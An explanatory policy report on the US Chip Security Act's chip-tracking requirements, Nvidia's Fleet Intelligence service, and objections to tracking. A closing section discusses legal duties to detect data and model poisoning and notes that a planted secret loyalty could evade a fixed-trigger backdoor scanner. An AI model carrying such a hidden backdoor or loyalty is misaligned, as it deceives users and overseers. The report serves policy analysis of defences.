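The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, but the official status line reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a count of 42–0. Huizenga said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry.

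Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to the House version (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) quoted unnamed sources who expected the Senate version to include it too. By November the Senate version included it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times), although the White House had not endorsed it.

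*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal involving Nvidia that month, which helped the bill by strengthening a push in both parties for tighter export controls.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the package. This was the last approval needed for its inclusion, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard the next day. Her sources said the bill had changed very little and the full package could be published within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia led lobbying that got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

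### What the bill would require

Until Congress publishes the final package, Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to what the bill would do. It covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that companies design or market for data centres. It exempts ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and any chip inside the United States.

The duty applies when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The main requirement would therefore not cover a chip already in Johor that stays with its owner, though Commerce could still check where it is and who owns it.

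Huizenga lists four kinds of acceptable "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

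Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a written statement from a large US cloud company about its data centre in Malaysia but require timed replies from a small Malaysian competitor. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged", but the June text would let Commerce accept audits alone.

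Timed replies suit the bill's purpose fairly well, because the main question is whether a chip has gone to a country of concern, not which building it is in. Countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

Location alone would not show whether a chip in China was there lawfully. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped.

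The June text requires "reliable verification" but gives no maximum rate of false alarms or misses. Commerce would have to settle this in its rules, on the following timetable:

| Deadline | Step | Date if the bill became law in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules | September 2027 |
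| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules and requires a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce reports on possible improvements, then again each year for three years | December 2028 |
| 2 years after the first assessment of improvements | Commerce may require the improved mechanisms | As late as December 2030 |

The first round of rules could require only techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A method perfected in 2027 would have to wait for the second round, which Commerce could decide not to hold. Rehman objects that these periods are far too long given how fast AI is changing. She notes that they are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner if Congress and the public pressed it to.

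The June text is also weaker than the March version on reporting. The March version required the final rules to include a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after the owner had been given reasonable time to fix a fault. Under the June version, the rules "may" include this duty. A failed check may be the only sign of diversion, but the duty would also produce reports about honest owners with slow connections.

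Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require manufacturers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because a future treaty on AI could use it.

Huizenga included limits in the June text to reassure industry. The bill cannot be read as directing Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area; or physical changes to chips for location checks. The limits do not ban these measures outright, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers.

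Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if they hurt US competitiveness and national security, and if the department's other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 redraft required only seven days' notice.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service. It is free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says the service is mainly for maintenance. It helps data centres find chips that are overheating, idle or about to fail.

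A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams data about the server and its GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service, including how busy they are, their power use and temperature, and any errors. The customer can view the data in an online portal, for all its chips or for one site. Nvidia describes the agent as "read-only", meaning it can't change the server's settings, and has published the source code so that customers can check what it collects.

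The service can also use Nvidia's existing attestation system to check a GPU's identity and firmware, once a day or on demand. These checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips but not attest them, even though Hopper supports attestation for confidential computing. The checks therefore don't cover the H100s and H200s that Hao Global admitted smuggling. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support the older A100 at all.

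Nvidia's technical description of the service does not explain how the service estimates location. The portal groups servers that a customer has enrolled at the same site, but if customers enter the site labels themselves, a dishonest customer could enter a false one. The delay-measuring software that Nvidia demonstrated earlier would give better evidence, but only if the GPU itself signed each timed reply, because the owner could alter the software agent.

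On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang faced questions in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

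This requirement is a real change from an optional service, and it covers a type of business that investigators suspect of diverting chips. But smugglers don't have to be cloud companies or foreign, and a requirement for foreign neoclouds would not have applied to Hao Global, which was based in Houston. The requirement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, unless Nvidia extends it.

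Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not said what share of its exported chips that is, but the share is probably small. Epoch's estimate of the number of GPUs that Malaysia alone imported in 2024 and 2025 is so high that 100,000 would be 36 per cent of it.

Nvidia also hasn't published how often the software gets a location wrong, and an auditor who doesn't know the error rate can't tell how much weight to give a failed check. The company hasn't said what happens to customers who refuse to install the software or whose chips fail the check, though it could refuse to sell them more chips.

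Much less is public about how other companies track their chips. The bill would require an approved mechanism for exports of AMD's data-centre GPUs as well as Nvidia's. The big US cloud companies already run their own foreign data centres and keep inventories of their equipment, so periodic statements may be their easiest option.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Foster, Nvidia had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia has since built a tracking product and now requires some customers to use it, which supports his account.

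"Untested" is a fairer criticism, since Nvidia requiring its software doesn't show how accurate the software is. The lack of a large public trial is a good reason not to punish owners yet for failing the check, but a weaker reason to reject the bill, which also accepts audits and tells Commerce to study feasibility first.

Another objection is that a tracking feature could make chips less secure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that building them in would create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

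Reber's argument is strong against a remote shut-off but much weaker against location checks, because a chip can answer a timed challenge without accepting any command to stop. The software that handles the exchange could still have flaws that an intruder could use. The July 2025 redraft said the bill could not be read to require a mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 text says "meaningfully undermine", which might allow a small added risk.

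A foreign buyer may also doubt Nvidia's claim that a chip has no hidden controls. Publishing the agent's source code lets the buyer inspect the agent, but not the GPU's firmware.

Customers also have reason to worry about privacy. The Fleet Intelligence agent collects data about machines, not the contents of a customer's models or files, but detailed records of power use can reveal AI training. A competitor who obtained those records might learn when a company began a large training run and how long it lasted.

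Location checks don't need most of this data. A verifier could collect only the chip's identity, its signature and the reply time, and make sharing maintenance data optional for customers. The bill would also require Commerce to clarify how its rules would apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. The bill covers only data-centre hardware, so it would not track home computers or gaming cards, but Commerce's record would still give the US government a detailed picture of foreign companies' computing power.

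Chip companies also fear losing sales to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, because some buyers may not want a US company to track them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. He expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If the ratio is five to one, a data centre would need 50,000 Huawei chips to match 10,000 of the best US ones, and few buyers would accept that to avoid a location check.

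McGuire's ratio is a reasonable argument that most commercial buyers would stay with US suppliers for now. The argument is weaker for governments that want computing power no foreign state can monitor and are willing to pay more for it. The bill could also help sellers, because it would require Commerce to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If Commerce loosened those rules, tracking could increase sales to countries that now have trouble getting licences.

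Honest buyers would bear some of the cost of catching smugglers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill's new duties on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which the law treats such duties as a major burden. The estimate covers companies that don't need an export licence but would have to give Commerce information on request. But it leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because budget rules don't count conditions attached to an export licence as duties on private companies. The office also expects the bill to lead to more licence refusals.

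The $12 million in expected government spending would pay for the equivalent of ten staff at BIS, not for landmark servers. If Nvidia pays for and runs the servers, regulators will depend on measurements made by the company that sold the chips. An independent operator would avoid this conflict of interest.

False alarms may be a bigger burden on an honest owner than the software. A faulty network connection could delay the owner's next shipment or prompt an inspection. The bill allows "reasonable time" to repair a mechanism before reporting a failure, which should help, but Commerce would have to decide how long that is.

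### Legal duties to check for poisoning

The law is vaguer about poisoned models than the Chip Security Act is about chips. Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, will have to take measures against attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained components they build on (model poisoning). Where appropriate, the measures must help to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks.

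Article 15's duty to detect poisoning comes close to a duty to test for it, but the article does not specify a test, an acceptable miss rate or how much of the data a provider must examine. A provider could run a filter that finds obvious triggers and argue that it had taken appropriate measures, even though the filter might miss poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*. The duty also depends on what a system is for, so a coding assistant with a backdoor might not count as high-risk.

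The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must protect them with adequate cybersecurity and evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Neither duty refers specifically to backdoors.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers follow these rules, is a little more specific. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to checking training data for signs of tampering, as part of their protection against insiders. The code does not prescribe a method for checking or a passing result.

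In the United States, NIST's 2025 guidance describes poisoning attacks and possible defences in much more technical detail, but it is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for models to meet.

A stricter law would have to specify a test, and no existing test is ready for that. If a regulator required every model to pass Microsoft's scanner, for example, an attacker could evade it by planting a secret loyalty instead of a fixed trigger. A duty to keep records of training data, and to investigate reports of suspicious behaviour, would be easier to enforce. Developers could comply using existing methods, and investigators could search the records once they knew what to look for.
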